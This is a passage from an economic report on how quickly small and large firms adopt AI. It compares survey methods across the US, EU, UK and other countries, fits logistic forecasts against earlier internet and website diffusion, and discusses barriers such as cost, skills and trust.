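| Ireland, 2025 | 17% | 58% | 41 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Germany, 2026 | 33% | 73% | 40 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15% | 63% | 48 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| United States, 2026 | 23% | 41% | 18 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The American gap looks much smaller, mainly because the rate for large American firms is so low. It seems unlikely that they really trail large German firms by more than 30 points. European statisticians ask about a list of technologies, such as text analysis and image recognition, and count a firm that uses any of them. A list reminds respondents of uses they might otherwise forget, and a large firm is more likely to use at least one item on it. BTOS has a single question about the previous two weeks, and at a large firm the respondent may not know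 whether other departments use AI.

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) draws on telephone interviews with 3,503 British businesses between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). The American rate in those months was 18 to 20%. British firms may be ahead, but the gap may also reflect the survey method, because a telephone interviewer can explain what counts as AI better than a form can.

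### How 18% becomes 78%

BTOS put adoption at 18% at the end of 2025, but two other American surveys gave much higher figures. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI, which produces text or images, for their jobs. The Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, put adoption at 78%.

Allen compares the three and concludes that the biggest reason for the differences is probably who is in each sample and what each survey counts. BTOS counts every firm once, while the SBU's 78% is weighted by employment, so it estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The table combines Allen's figures on firm sizes with the latest BTOS averages from Willison.

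| Workers | Share of all firms | Share of all workers | Share of SBU answers | AI use in BTOS, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 38.2% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 19.5% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 27.4% | 40.7% |

(The 22.6% is a simple average of the rates for four smaller size groups.)

Weighting each rate in the last column by the group's share of firms gives an average of 23%. Weighting by share of workers instead gives 34%, only 11 points more, and no weighting of these four groups could give an average above 40.7%. The SBU's mix of firms doesn't explain much either. Applying the BTOS rates to that mix and counting every firm once gives about 30%, whereas the SBU's own figure on that basis is 69%.

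The figures for late 2025 can be used to estimate what makes up the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the BTOS rate at 32% when weighted by employment, so weighting accounts for 14 points. The SBU also gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 54% of workers were at firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so another 24 points come from firms that used only other technologies on the list. The remaining 22 points probably reflect who answered, what they counted as use and which firms agreed to take part. The breakdown is only approximate, since the BTOS question isn't limited to chatbots, but it suggests that the questions and the people answering them matter more than Allen's explanation implies.

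Executives may know more about their firms than the people who fill in BTOS forms. They may also feel pressure to look up to date, a bias that Allen considers possible but unproven. Many count even light use as using AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

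Surveys of workers give higher figures for a different reason. An office assistant who drafts letters with a free chatbot uses AI at work, but the owner may not know, or may not count it as the business using AI. The difference appears even within BTOS, where 18% of firms said in the winter of 2025–26 that the business used AI in at least one function, while 23% said that their workers used it in their tasks. Many workers who use AI don't use it much. In the Real-Time Population Survey, only 12% of all workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

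Estimates for Germany also differ. The official rate for 2026 is 37%, but *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), by the digital industry's trade association Bitkom, gives 57%. Bitkom surveyed only firms with at least 20 workers, according to dpa-AFX's *Mehrheit der Unternehmen nutzt KI* (2026), while the official survey covers firms with ten or more. Engels and Scheufen (2026) found in *KI in Unternehmen* that six in ten firms in industry and related services used AI, often only free tools.

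In a Eurobarometer survey, 42% of small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps" said they used AI or "algorithmic management", according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Algorithmic management includes scheduling software that may contain no AI, so the share using AI may be lower. Most users described their use as limited and experimental.

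The highest figure comes from Intuit, which sells the QuickBooks accounting program. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports that 88% of the British small businesses Intuit surveyed used AI regularly, up from 68% in October 2025. The government's rate for British businesses earlier in the year was 32%. If Intuit surveyed its own customers, its sample has the same weakness as the vendor's list of names in the Hong Kong EDI study, and it misses owners who still keep their accounts on paper. Intuit's figure is more useful for tracking change than for measuring how many firms use AI, and only if the company recruits firms the same way each time.

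### Are small firms catching up?

In September 2025, the US Small Business Administration Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* reported that 6.3% of small firms and 11.1% of large ones had used AI six months earlier, and that the small-firm rate had since risen to 8.8%. Small firms here are those with fewer than 250 workers, which make up 99% of American employers.

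The announcement gives no new rate for large firms, so its figures alone can't show how the gap changed. A chart of the same BTOS data reproduced by Willison shows the rate for large firms peaking at around 14% in July 2025 and falling to about 12% by August. The gap narrowed from 4.8 percentage points to 3.2 if measured with the August figure, but widened to 5.2 with the July figure. The ratio of the large-firm rate to the small-firm rate fell in both cases, from 1.8 to 1.4 with the August figure or 1.6 with the July figure, so small firms gained some ground in relative terms. But much of the apparent catching up came from a temporary dip among large firms.

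Two months later the Bureau changed its question, and the rate of AI use then rose more clearly with firm size. Under the old wording, firms with 1 to 4 workers had used AI more than slightly larger firms, and Allen found similar rates for firms with under 50, 50 to 99 and 100 to 249 workers. A likely reason for the change is that large firms have many functions besides production, such as recruitment, legal work and marketing, and the old question did not cover AI used only in those.

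In its review of the data to May 2026, the Bureau found that AI use had risen among firms with at least 20 workers but had not changed significantly among smaller ones. In early May, 37% of firms with 250 or more workers used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer.

AI use among the smallest firms was probably growing too, but too slowly for the survey to distinguish from chance. Firms with 20 or more workers are only about a tenth of American employers, so their rate would have had to rise by about 17 points to account for all of the 1.7-point rise in the national rate between mid-December and early May. It rose by much less than that.

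By October the growth was obvious. On the latest averages, 23.3% of firms with 1 to 4 workers use AI, compared with 21.1% of those with 5 to 9, 22.1% of those with 10 to 19 and 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The smallest firms are about level with firms with 20 to 49 workers, and those with 5 to 19 are slightly behind, although differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

Small firms are still less likely than large ones to use AI. Because 95% of firms have fewer than 50 workers, the national rate is a good approximation of the small-firm rate. Its twelve-week average rose from 17.9% in January 2026 to 23.3% in October. The rate for firms with 250 or more workers rose from around 30% to 40.7%. The gap grew from about 12 percentage points to 17, but large firms remained about 1.7 times as likely to use AI.

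The SBA's researchers also suggested that small firms were about a year behind large ones, but the new figures point to a longer lag. If the share of small firms using AI keeps rising by about two-thirds of a percentage point a month, it will reach 30% in mid-2027, roughly a year and a half after large firms were at that level.

There is no sign that small firms in Europe are generally catching up either. Colajanni (2026) studied 2021 to 2025 in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* and found small and medium-sized firms behind large ones in every country examined. Retail-News reports that in Germany, AI use rose faster in large firms than in small ones in the year to 2026.

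Part of the size gap may arise because a firm with more workers is more likely to have at least one who uses AI. Suppose every worker had the same 6% chance of using AI in a way that the firm would report. Then 22% of firms with 4 workers would count as users, as would 71% of firms with 20 and practically every firm with 250. The measured gap is much smaller, perhaps because large firms don't report use by a few individuals. A higher adoption rate among large firms therefore doesn't prove that their workers use AI more than workers in small firms do.

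### Which small firms use it

AI use varies more by industry than by firm size, at least in the American figures. At the end of 2025, 37% of information firms, such as publishers and software companies, used AI, compared with 33% in professional services, 24% in real estate, 13% in wholesale trade and 8% in hotels and restaurants. Information firms were more than four times as likely to use AI as hotels and restaurants, while the largest firms are less than twice as likely to use it as the smallest. In Finland, 96% of firms in publishing, content production and computer services used AI in 2026.

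AI use also varies within broad industries. Health care and social assistance is slightly above the American average, but nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, according to Kent Applied. In the British survey, 45% of real estate businesses used AI. Estate agents spend much of their time writing descriptions and answering enquiries, which chatbots do well, while most of the work in a care home or a restaurant kitchen is physical.

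AI use varies even more between countries than between industries. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5.2% in Romania, BTA reports. These differences seem to be larger among small firms than large ones. In Germany, 33% of small firms use AI, compared with 15% in Latvia, while the figures for large firms are 73% and 63%. As with internet technology, a large firm's own expertise may partly make up for what its location lacks. McElheran and colleagues found that a handful of US cities led early use of AI among start-ups.

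Young firms use AI more than old ones, both in the American surveys that Allen reviews and in the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues study. Since young firms also tend to be small, they raise the average rate of AI use among small firms. An established shop with eight workers may therefore be further behind large firms than that average suggests.

The evidence on owners comes from the 2018 survey. Among its young, fast-moving firms, McElheran and colleagues found that AI use was highest where owners were younger, better educated and more experienced, including some who wanted to bring new ideas to market. The link between these traits and AI use may be weaker now that trying AI requires only a browser, though an owner still has to think of trying it.

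### "No suitable use"

In the second half of 2025, two-thirds of German workplaces did not use AI, and 88% of those saw no suitable use for it, according to *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026), from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB). The figures cover workplaces of all sizes, but they largely describe small ones because most workplaces are small. Similarly, the most common reason American firms gave for not using AI in the first BTOS supplement on AI, in the winter of 2023–24, was that it did not apply to their business.

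Owners without websites said much the same 25 years ago, and it is just as hard to tell now whether owners who don't use AI have looked into it. To find out, IAB estimated how much AI could speed up the tasks done at each workplace. Among non-users, 91% saw no suitable use for AI where the potential for speeding up work was lowest, and 85% still saw none where it was highest. IAB researcher Christian Kagerl concludes that some of the potential is going unused.

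This comparison understates how well owners judge whether AI would be useful to them, because many of those with an obvious use for it have already adopted it and no longer count as non-users. In the high-potential group, 41% of workplaces used AI, compared with 13% in the low-potential group. About 50% of all workplaces in the high-potential group had no AI and saw no use for it, compared with 79% in the low-potential group. Owners' answers do reflect the nature of their work to some extent, but half is still a large share for the workplaces best suited to AI.

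Some of those owners may be right. A heating engineer who spends two hours a week on quotes and emails might save an hour with a chatbot, but may not think that worth the trouble of checking its prices. Others probably haven't looked closely. About a third of non-users said they lacked knowledge of AI and 88% saw no use for it, so at least a fifth must have given both answers. People who know little about AI are poorly placed to judge that it has no use.

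About a third of non-users cited a shortage of skilled staff, and similar shares cited incompatible computer systems and missing or inadequate data. Manufacturers cited these problems much more often than service firms did. About a third of non-users also mentioned legal uncertainty and data protection, especially in finance and health care.

In the Eurobarometer survey, firms instead cited high costs and a lack of skills as barriers to wider use. The two surveys may have reached firms at different stages, since a firm has no reason to worry about the price of AI until it has found a use for it. Kagerl recommends that firms try AI on specific tasks, and notes that new uses can appear quickly as the models improve. An owner who found a chatbot useless in 2024 may get a different result from the same test today.

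## AI's pace and size gap measured against the earlier technologies

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 8.1% to 20.0% between 2023 and 2025. The share of Australian businesses with a web presence rose similarly, from 6% to 16%, between 1998 and 2000, so the Australian figures after 2000 can serve as a rough test of forecasts for AI.

### Equal speeds, different destinations

Griliches's logistic formula converts each rise into a speed, b. The statistical offices don't publish such speeds or forecasts, so the ones below are new calculations from their published rates, with an assumed ceiling of 100%.

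In 1998, 6% of Australian businesses had a web presence. The ratio of businesses with one to those without was 6/94, which has a natural logarithm of −2.75. Two years later the ratio was 16/84, with a logarithm of −1.66. The logarithm rose by 1.09 in two years, so b is about 0.55 a year. For AI in the EU, the logarithm rose from −2.43 to −1.39, also in two years, so b is about 0.52 a year.

The difference between 0.55 and 0.52 is within rounding error. The Australian Bureau of Statistics rounded its rates to whole percentages, so the speed calculated from them could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.61. Internet access in the same Australian businesses rose from 29% to 56% over those two years, a speed of 0.57. The three technologies therefore had practically the same early speed.

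The table shows what a forecaster in 2000 would have expected from the Australian figures for 1998 and 2000, and what happened.

| June | Web presence, forecast with 100% ceiling | Web presence, forecast with 25% ceiling | Web presence, actual | Internet access, forecast with 100% ceiling | Internet access, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 25% | 20% | 22% | 69% | 69% |
| 2002 | 36% | 23% | 24% | 80% | 72% |
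| 2003 | 50% | 24% | 23% | 88% | 71% |
| 2006 | 84% | 25% | 30% | 97% | 81% |

When the ceiling was set at 100%, both forecasts were fairly accurate for a year. By 2003, the forecast for web presence was more than twice the actual rate. Internet access also fell behind its forecast, but it reached 87% in 2008, about five years later than predicted. Web presence did not pass 50% until 2017, about 14 years later than predicted.

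A ceiling of 25% fits the web figures up to 2003 very well, but nobody could have known that in 2000. Two points fit any ceiling above 16% perfectly, because the speed adjusts to suit. (With a ceiling of 25%, b is 0.86 instead of 0.55.)

Web presence slowed partly because its early growth had come mainly from businesses going online, and new connections almost stopped after 2001. Between 1998 and 2000, the share of businesses online grew 1.9-fold, while the share of those businesses with a web presence grew only 1.4-fold, from about 21% to 29%. The latter share then stayed at 32 or 33% from 2001 to 2003.

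AI's growth doesn't depend on new internet connections, because 91% of EU firms with at least ten workers were already online in 2005. But it may have other temporary sources. Some of the new users since 2023 are probably firms whose staff already used chatbots at home, or whose software suppliers added AI to a program the firm already had. Once most such firms use AI, the rest could adopt it much more slowly.

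### What a forecast for AI is worth

The next table applies the same method to AI in the EU, using the rates for 2023 and 2025 and three possible ceilings.

| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 50% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| 2027 | 27% | 35% | 41% |
| 2028 | 29% | 41% | 54% |
| 2030 | 30% | 47% | 77% |

The forecasts differ by only five points for 2026 but by 47 points for 2030, so the EU's 2026 rate will be a weak test of which ceiling is right.

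National figures for 2026 show no slowdown yet. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the speed is 0.51 for Germany, where Destatis reported a rise from 26% to 37%, 0.49 for Latvia and 0.69 for Finland. This gives some support to the expectation that AI will spread to most firms, but the Australian forecast was also close in its first year.

According to Statistics Finland, 55% of Finnish firms were using AI by spring 2026, as were 83% of those with at least 100 employees. These figures rule out a low ceiling on adoption in Finland, but not in Latvia or Romania. The ceiling for hybrid corn varied across American regions, and the ceiling for AI may vary just as much across countries with different industries.

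A forecast for AI made two years earlier would have erred in the opposite direction, by being too low. AI use in the EU was 7.7% in 2021 and barely higher in 2023, according to data.europa.eu. Those two rates give a speed of 0.03. At that speed, AI use would have reached 8.5% in 2025 and 20% only in about 2060, but it was already 20.0% in 2025.

The likely reason is the arrival of general-purpose chatbots. The logistic formula has a fixed speed and ceiling of adoption, but a much better product can change both. AI models are still improving quickly, so even a correct estimate of today's ceiling could be wrong next year.

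The comparison between AI and websites has other weaknesses too:

- The Australian rates include micro-firms and the European ones don't. Among Australian businesses with ten or more workers, 47% already had a web presence in 2001, so AI in the EU is at an earlier stage than its 20% suggests beside the Australian series.
- A firm either has a web presence or lacks one, but it can count as an AI user in the European survey by several routes.
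- A website can stay up for years after anyone last touched it. A firm that tries a chatbot and gives it up should drop out of the count of AI users.

These differences don't show whether the adoption ceiling for AI is higher or lower than the one for websites, but they do mean that spreading at the same speed is no reason to expect the same ceiling. On this evidence, a one-year forecast for AI is reasonable, but a five-year forecast is mostly a guess about the ceiling.

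### How wide is AI's size gap?

The 2025 rates for AI by firm size come from the European Commission's *Commission reports show continued growth of European SMEs* (2026). The table compares them with rates for earlier technologies from Reis and Eurostat. Eurostat's social media rates are taken from The Brussels Times. The three measures of the gap were again calculated for this report.

| Technology in the EU | Small firms | Large firms | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
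|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access, 2005 | 90% | 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Website, 2005 | 57% | 90% | 33 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| Order system linked internally, 2005 | 31% | 68% | 37 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Online sales, 2004 | 10% | 31% | 21 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| ERP, 2025 | 41% | 89% | 48 | 2.2 | 11.6 |
| Social media, 2025 | 61% | 89% | 29 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| AI, 2025 | 17% | 55% | 38 | 3.2 | 6.0 |

Of the seven technologies, AI has the widest size gap by ratio, the second widest in percentage points and the fourth widest by odds ratio. A writer could therefore use the ratio to argue that AI is leaving small firms behind, or the odds ratio to argue that it is an ordinary technology.

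Reis wrote in 2006 that the gap between small and large firms was wider for more advanced technologies. Reis compared internet access, which 90% of small firms and 99% of large firms had, with linked systems, which 31% and 68% had. The gap is wider for linked systems in percentage points (37 against 9), but wider for internet access by odds ratio (11.0 against 4.7).

How common a technology is biases both the ratio and the gap in percentage points. When 90% of small firms have a technology, large firms can be at most 1.11 times as likely to have it, so the ratio makes the gap look small for widespread technologies. The gap in points must be small when both rates are close to 0% or both are close to 100%.

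The odds ratio avoids these limits but becomes unstable near 100%, as with Australian websites. The 99% for large firms' internet access could have been anything from 98.5% to 99.5% before rounding, so the odds ratio could be anywhere from 7 to 22. In Denmark, 97% of small firms and 100% of large ones had internet access in 2005, so the odds ratio has no finite value, even though a three-point gap hardly matters.

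In Latvia's 2026 survey, 33.0% of small firms and 96.1% of large ones use ERP, an odds ratio of 50, according to the country's statistical office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde. If Latvia had 250 large firms, about ten would lack ERP, and installing it in five of them would roughly double the odds ratio.

A better method is to compare technologies that have reached about the same share of small firms, because the three measures then agree. In Latvia, 15.3% of small firms and 62.9% of large firms use AI, while 15.8% and 61.6% use CRM software. These figures come from the same survey in the same year, and AI's size gap is almost identical to CRM's on all three measures.

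In the EU, 11% of small firms and 41% of large ones used AI in 2024, according to Eurostat figures given by Inzonex. Online selling there had reached 10% of small firms and 31% of large ones in 2004, and business intelligence software had reached 11% and 69% in 2025. In Germany, 33% of small firms and 73% of large ones used AI in 2026, close to the EU's rates for linked order systems in 2005. So at similar rates of use among small firms, AI's gap is wider than that for online selling, much narrower than that for business intelligence software, and roughly typical of business software.

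That is disappointing for a technology that anyone can try in a browser. But it is not very surprising, because a substantial gap also remained in social media use even though accounts were free.

### Three years behind, or twenty?

The EU's gap in AI use can also appear to grow, shrink or stay about the same, depending on the measure. TechRound, a technology news site, gives Eurostat's rates for 2023 as 6.4% for small firms and 30.4% for large ones. By 2025 the difference had grown from 24 percentage points to 38, the ratio of the large-firm rate to the small-firm rate had fallen from 4.8 to 3.2, and the odds ratio had fallen from 6.4 to 5.6 and then risen to 6.0. This pattern is much the same as in the invented case where small firms follow the same curve as large ones at a fixed distance.

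If the curves for small and large firms have the same shape, the lag between them in years is the logarithm of the odds ratio divided by the speed. The two speeds average 0.53, so the lag is 1.79/0.53, or 3.4 years. Small firms would then reach 55%, the large-firm rate in 2025, during 2028.

Small firms lagged large ones by far longer with earlier technologies. In Latvia, 65.9% of small firms had a website in 2026, about the same share as large firms had in 2005 (65%), a lag of 21 years. A lag of three or four years for AI would be a great improvement, but that figure is a forecast, whereas the Latvian lag was observed. The same kind of forecast failed for Australian websites.

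In Germany, small firms have lost ground by this measure. *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption*, a 2026 research note, reports German adoption rates for 2025 of 23.1% among small firms and 57.0% among large ones. Between 2025 and 2026, the gap grew from 34 percentage points to 40, and the odds ratio rose from 4.4 to 5.5. Extending the comparison to earlier years is risky, according to the note, because the definition of a German enterprise changed in 2025.

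### A broader question, a narrower gap

Adoption rates also depend on how much use counts as adoption. *L’IA s’installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms with at least 20 workers, conducted from February to April 2026. The survey found that 67% used generative AI, but most of this use was limited or experimental. Adjusted for industry, the rate was 64% among firms with 20 to 49 workers and 83% among those with at least 1,000.

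That is a gap of 19 points, half the EU's gap in 2025, with an odds ratio of only 2.7. France may differ from the rest of the EU, the survey came a year later, and it leaves out retailers and firms with 10 to 19 workers. Still, a question that includes experiments should bring small and large firms' rates closer together, because almost any firm can let somebody try a chatbot, while building AI into its work takes money and staff that large firms are more likely to have.

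European Central Bank research found an even bigger gap between trying AI and relying on it. According to PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered ‘Intensive’ AI Users*, 70% of the firms surveyed used AI, but only 7% of euro-area firms used it intensively. Eurostat's rate for 2025 lies between the two, at 20%.

These three rates would put AI at three different places on an S-curve. If the ceiling is 100%, the spread has barely begun at 7%, is speeding up at 20% and is already slowing at 70%. It helps to settle which rate is meant before debating how fast AI is spreading. The curve for intensive use is probably the most important for small firms' productivity, but there are too few comparable surveys to draw it.

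### Is AI spreading faster than the internet or the PC?

Many reports describe AI's spread as the fastest of any major technology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, say AI has been adopted faster than the personal computer, and that at least 700 million people now use the leading systems every week. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, write that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two. Anthropic, the report's publisher, makes the AI system Claude.

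Appel and colleagues rely on *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming used the Real-Time Population Survey to compare the adoption of generative AI, the internet and the PC in the United States. In August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT, about 39% of adults under 65 used generative AI. The internet had reached 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995, and the PC had reached 20% three years after IBM launched its first model in 1981.

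This is good evidence that individuals took up AI unusually fast. But Bick and colleagues found that, at work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC. Much of the overall lead therefore comes from people using AI at home, which doesn't require changing anyone's job.

The comparison also depends on the starting year chosen for each technology. Apple was selling a personal computer in 1977, so counting from then would make the PC's spread look slower. Universities had used the internet for years before 1995, and firms had used AI for years before ChatGPT. The American survey of 2018 found that nearly 6% of firms had some form of AI. Counting from 2018 instead of 2022 removes much of AI's lead.

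Cost also matters. The first IBM PC cost more than $1,500, while ChatGPT was free and ran on machines people already owned. Appel and colleagues give existing digital infrastructure and ease of use as reasons for AI's speed. In 1994, only 49% of Australian businesses had a computer, so the rest would have had to buy one before going online. AI's fast start is partly the result of 40 years of spending on computers, telephone lines and broadband.

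Counting firms instead of people gives a different ranking. The Australian series is the closest match for the American BTOS because both include micro-firms. The next table measures the internet's spread from mid-1995 and AI's from November 2022.

| Years since the start | Internet access, Australian firms | Web presence, Australian firms | AI use, American firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 6% | 17% |
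| 4 | | | about 25% |
| 5 | 56% | 16% | |
| 6 | 69% | 22% | |

By this count, AI has spread more slowly than internet access but faster than websites. To match internet access, AI would have to reach 56% of American firms by late 2027, more than double its present share.

The surveys cover different countries and ask different questions. The BTOS question covers AI use in the previous two weeks, which is a stricter test than having an internet connection. The French survey suggests that a looser question would raise the AI rate. Even so, the claim that AI is spreading faster than the internet is well supported for people but doubtful for firms. The doubt applies especially to small firms, which make up most of both samples.

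### Shorter lags, unequal use

Longer-term evidence also seems to point to fast adoption of AI. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated how long each technology took to reach each country after it was invented. This adoption lag averaged 45 years, but it was shorter for newer technologies.

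This trend does not necessarily mean that small firms will adopt AI in record time, because an adoption lag in this sense is only the wait before a country's S-curve begins. In Griliches's terms, it concerns the start of the spread and need not indicate the ceiling or which firms come last. Electricity, for example, took over 30 years to reach American farm households after it reached the cities, according to Appel and colleagues.

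In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri distinguished a technology's adoption lag, or how long it took to reach a country, from its penetration, or how much the country used it once it had arrived. They found that over the past two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in adoption lags but widened in penetration.

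AI seems to fit both findings so far. Chatbots became available across most of the world within months, so the adoption lag was close to zero, but use is very unequal. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Appel and colleagues divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. The result was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria.

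These figures cover one company's product, and four years is too short a time to tell low penetration from a late start. Comin and Mestieri studied countries, and small firms may not behave like poor countries. Still, the European record somewhat resembles what they found. By 2005, 90% of small EU firms had internet access, only nine points behind large ones. Twenty years later, the gap in ERP use was 48 points.

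## Which of the earlier obstacles AI removes

Nearly all small European firms got online, but most never installed ERP software, which cost more, often needed expert help and required people to change how they worked. Anyone can start using a chatbot without a server, a consultant or a new stock system. If AI removes the obstacles that stopped small firms from adopting ERP, small firms should in time use AI about as widely and as deeply as large firms do.

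### Price

A basic chatbot is free, and a paid one costs little compared with a worker's time. A €20 monthly subscription pays for itself if it saves a worker who costs €25 an hour about 12 minutes a week.

Few firms seem to find the price of AI a serious problem. In June 2026 the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, asked firms what had prevented or delayed their use of AI in the previous three months. Between 7 and 14% named cost, depending on the size of the firm. Firms in manufacturing, retail and hospitality most often used free software.

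Cost still appears near the top of other lists. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that cost, skills and trust were the main obstacles among 1,320 British micro and small businesses. Some owners may be thinking of the hours they would spend choosing and learning a tool, or of a custom system, which is still expensive.

The companies that build Claude into their own software also seem to care little about price. Appel and colleagues found that the tasks these companies used it for most tended to be the more expensive ones. But the data cover only Anthropic's paying customers, so they leave out any firms that the price put off.

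The cost of using AI for a given task has been falling fast. This hardly matters to an owner who writes a few emails with a chatbot, but it matters for work that AI repeats thousands of times. A wholesaler that receives 4,600 orders a year might spend a minute typing in each one, at a cost of about 42 cents. If AI costs 50 cents per order, typing is cheaper. At 5 cents, AI would save the wholesaler about €1,700 a year, less the cost of setting up the system and checking for mistakes. In the threshold model, falling prices will therefore lead firms to automate more of this repetitive work, but probably won't add many chatbot users.

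### Skill

A chatbot takes instructions in ordinary language, but a lack of expertise was still one of the most common barriers in the ONS survey. About 18% of firms with 100 to 249 workers said it had held them back.

AI includes more than chatbots. *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (Garbers and Gregory, 2026) found that European firms needed basic data skills to adopt AI, and that specialised skills such as machine learning helped further. A bakery that wants to predict Saturday's demand for bread needs sales records from past Saturdays, and someone who notices that there was a street festival on one of them.

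Judging a chatbot's answer takes more skill than getting one. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 British firms by the government's science and technology department (DSIT), found in early 2025 that 84% of firms using AI had people check its output at least to some extent. Small firms know enough to do this in their own trade. A plumber can see that a list of parts is wrong but may miss a mistake in a chatbot's tax advice, which is where the plumber most needs help.

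AI also comes built into programs that firms already have, so the owner doesn't need to find a supplier or learn a new system. Until more small firms install ERP, AI built into it will reach a much smaller share of them than of large firms, but AI in accounting software should reach many more small firms. *Who Adopts AI?*, a study of Danish firms, found that size and digital maturity predicted both whether a firm adopted AI and how many parts of the business used it. AI that comes with other software may therefore preserve some of the old gap between small and large firms.

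### Knowing what the tool is for

In the DSIT survey, 51% of firms did not see AI as relevant to them, and only 5% planned to adopt it.

By the next year's survey, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, use had doubled from 16% to 32%. If only the firms with plans had started using AI, the figure would have reached 21%. So if the two samples are comparable, at least a third of the users in 2026 were either new firms or firms that had no plans the year before. Many owners without plans had evidently not decided against AI.

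Small firms can test whether AI is useful more easily than they could test the internet. Canadian owners in the early 2000s had to spend time and money before they could tell whether the internet would pay. An owner can now paste an old enquiry into a chatbot, compare the reply with the one the firm sent, and know within ten minutes whether the tool is good at that job.

The owner still has to think of a job for AI to do. A chatbot can suggest some, but it will produce a plausible list for any firm, including one with little to gain from AI. Choosing from that list takes much the same judgement as finding a use without help. Most British users in 2025 had considered AI for about a year before introducing it, although they could have tried it in an afternoon. They may have spent much of that year waiting for an example from a firm like theirs.

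### Trust

AI has added an obstacle, because a firm has to decide how far to rely on each answer a chatbot gives. A chatbot can answer ten questions well and invent a delivery date in response to the eleventh, while an accounting program that works today will add up the same figures correctly tomorrow.

The extra checking uses some of the time that AI saves. If writing a quote takes 30 minutes by hand but 5 minutes with a chatbot, plus 15 minutes to check, the firm saves 10 minutes instead of 25. Checking takes less time when the work has an obvious right answer, such as whether an invoice matches the order.

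Firms in the DSIT survey worried most about data security and accuracy, but most said such concerns had not stopped or delayed them. Firms that did not use AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they didn't understand how it would work in their business, so better information might reassure some of them. Other doubts were ethical, and 80% of the firms that named ethics as a barrier called it a significant one, a higher share than among firms that named cost or regulation.

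Trust matters more once AI can act as well as write. An owner can catch a mistake in a draft before sending it, but if an AI agent pays the wrong supplier, the money has left the account before the owner can check. Firms were more likely to expect significant barriers with AI agents (32%) than with tools that produce text (18%).

### Many users, few functions

Chatbots have made it easy to start using AI, but most firms have not gone far beyond that. In the US Census Bureau's winter 2025–26 supplement, to which about 117,000 businesses replied, 57% of the firms using AI applied it in three or fewer business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* lists sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%) as the most common. Since 18% of all firms used AI, only about 8% of all firms used it in four or more functions.

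The tasks workers use AI for show the same pattern. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information and 47% for analysing documents. About 65% of firms limited it to three or fewer tasks. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks, without replacing any or creating new ones.

Few of the firms that use AI seem to use it extensively. This looks much like the early internet, when only about one in seven of the large American workplaces online had gone beyond basic use ("participation") to more advanced use ("enhancement"). According to the ONS, one in ten British AI users with at least ten workers used it extensively in June 2026. *83 per cent of London and South East AI users report efficiency* (Ingham, 2026) reports research by the bank NatWest in which 6% of firms had reached "transformation".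 In the SME Web survey, 21% used AI regularly and 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business.

Counting the functions that use AI is a rough measure of depth, though, and it can understate depth in small firms. A café with four workers may have only three or four functions. A law firm that rebuilds all its research around AI has changed more than a firm that tries a chatbot in six departments.

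The British figures on extensive use give a surprising result when combined with the adoption rates.

| Workers | Firms using AI | Users that use it extensively | Extensive users as a share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 28% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 10 or more | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 250 or more | 49% | 9% | 4.4% |

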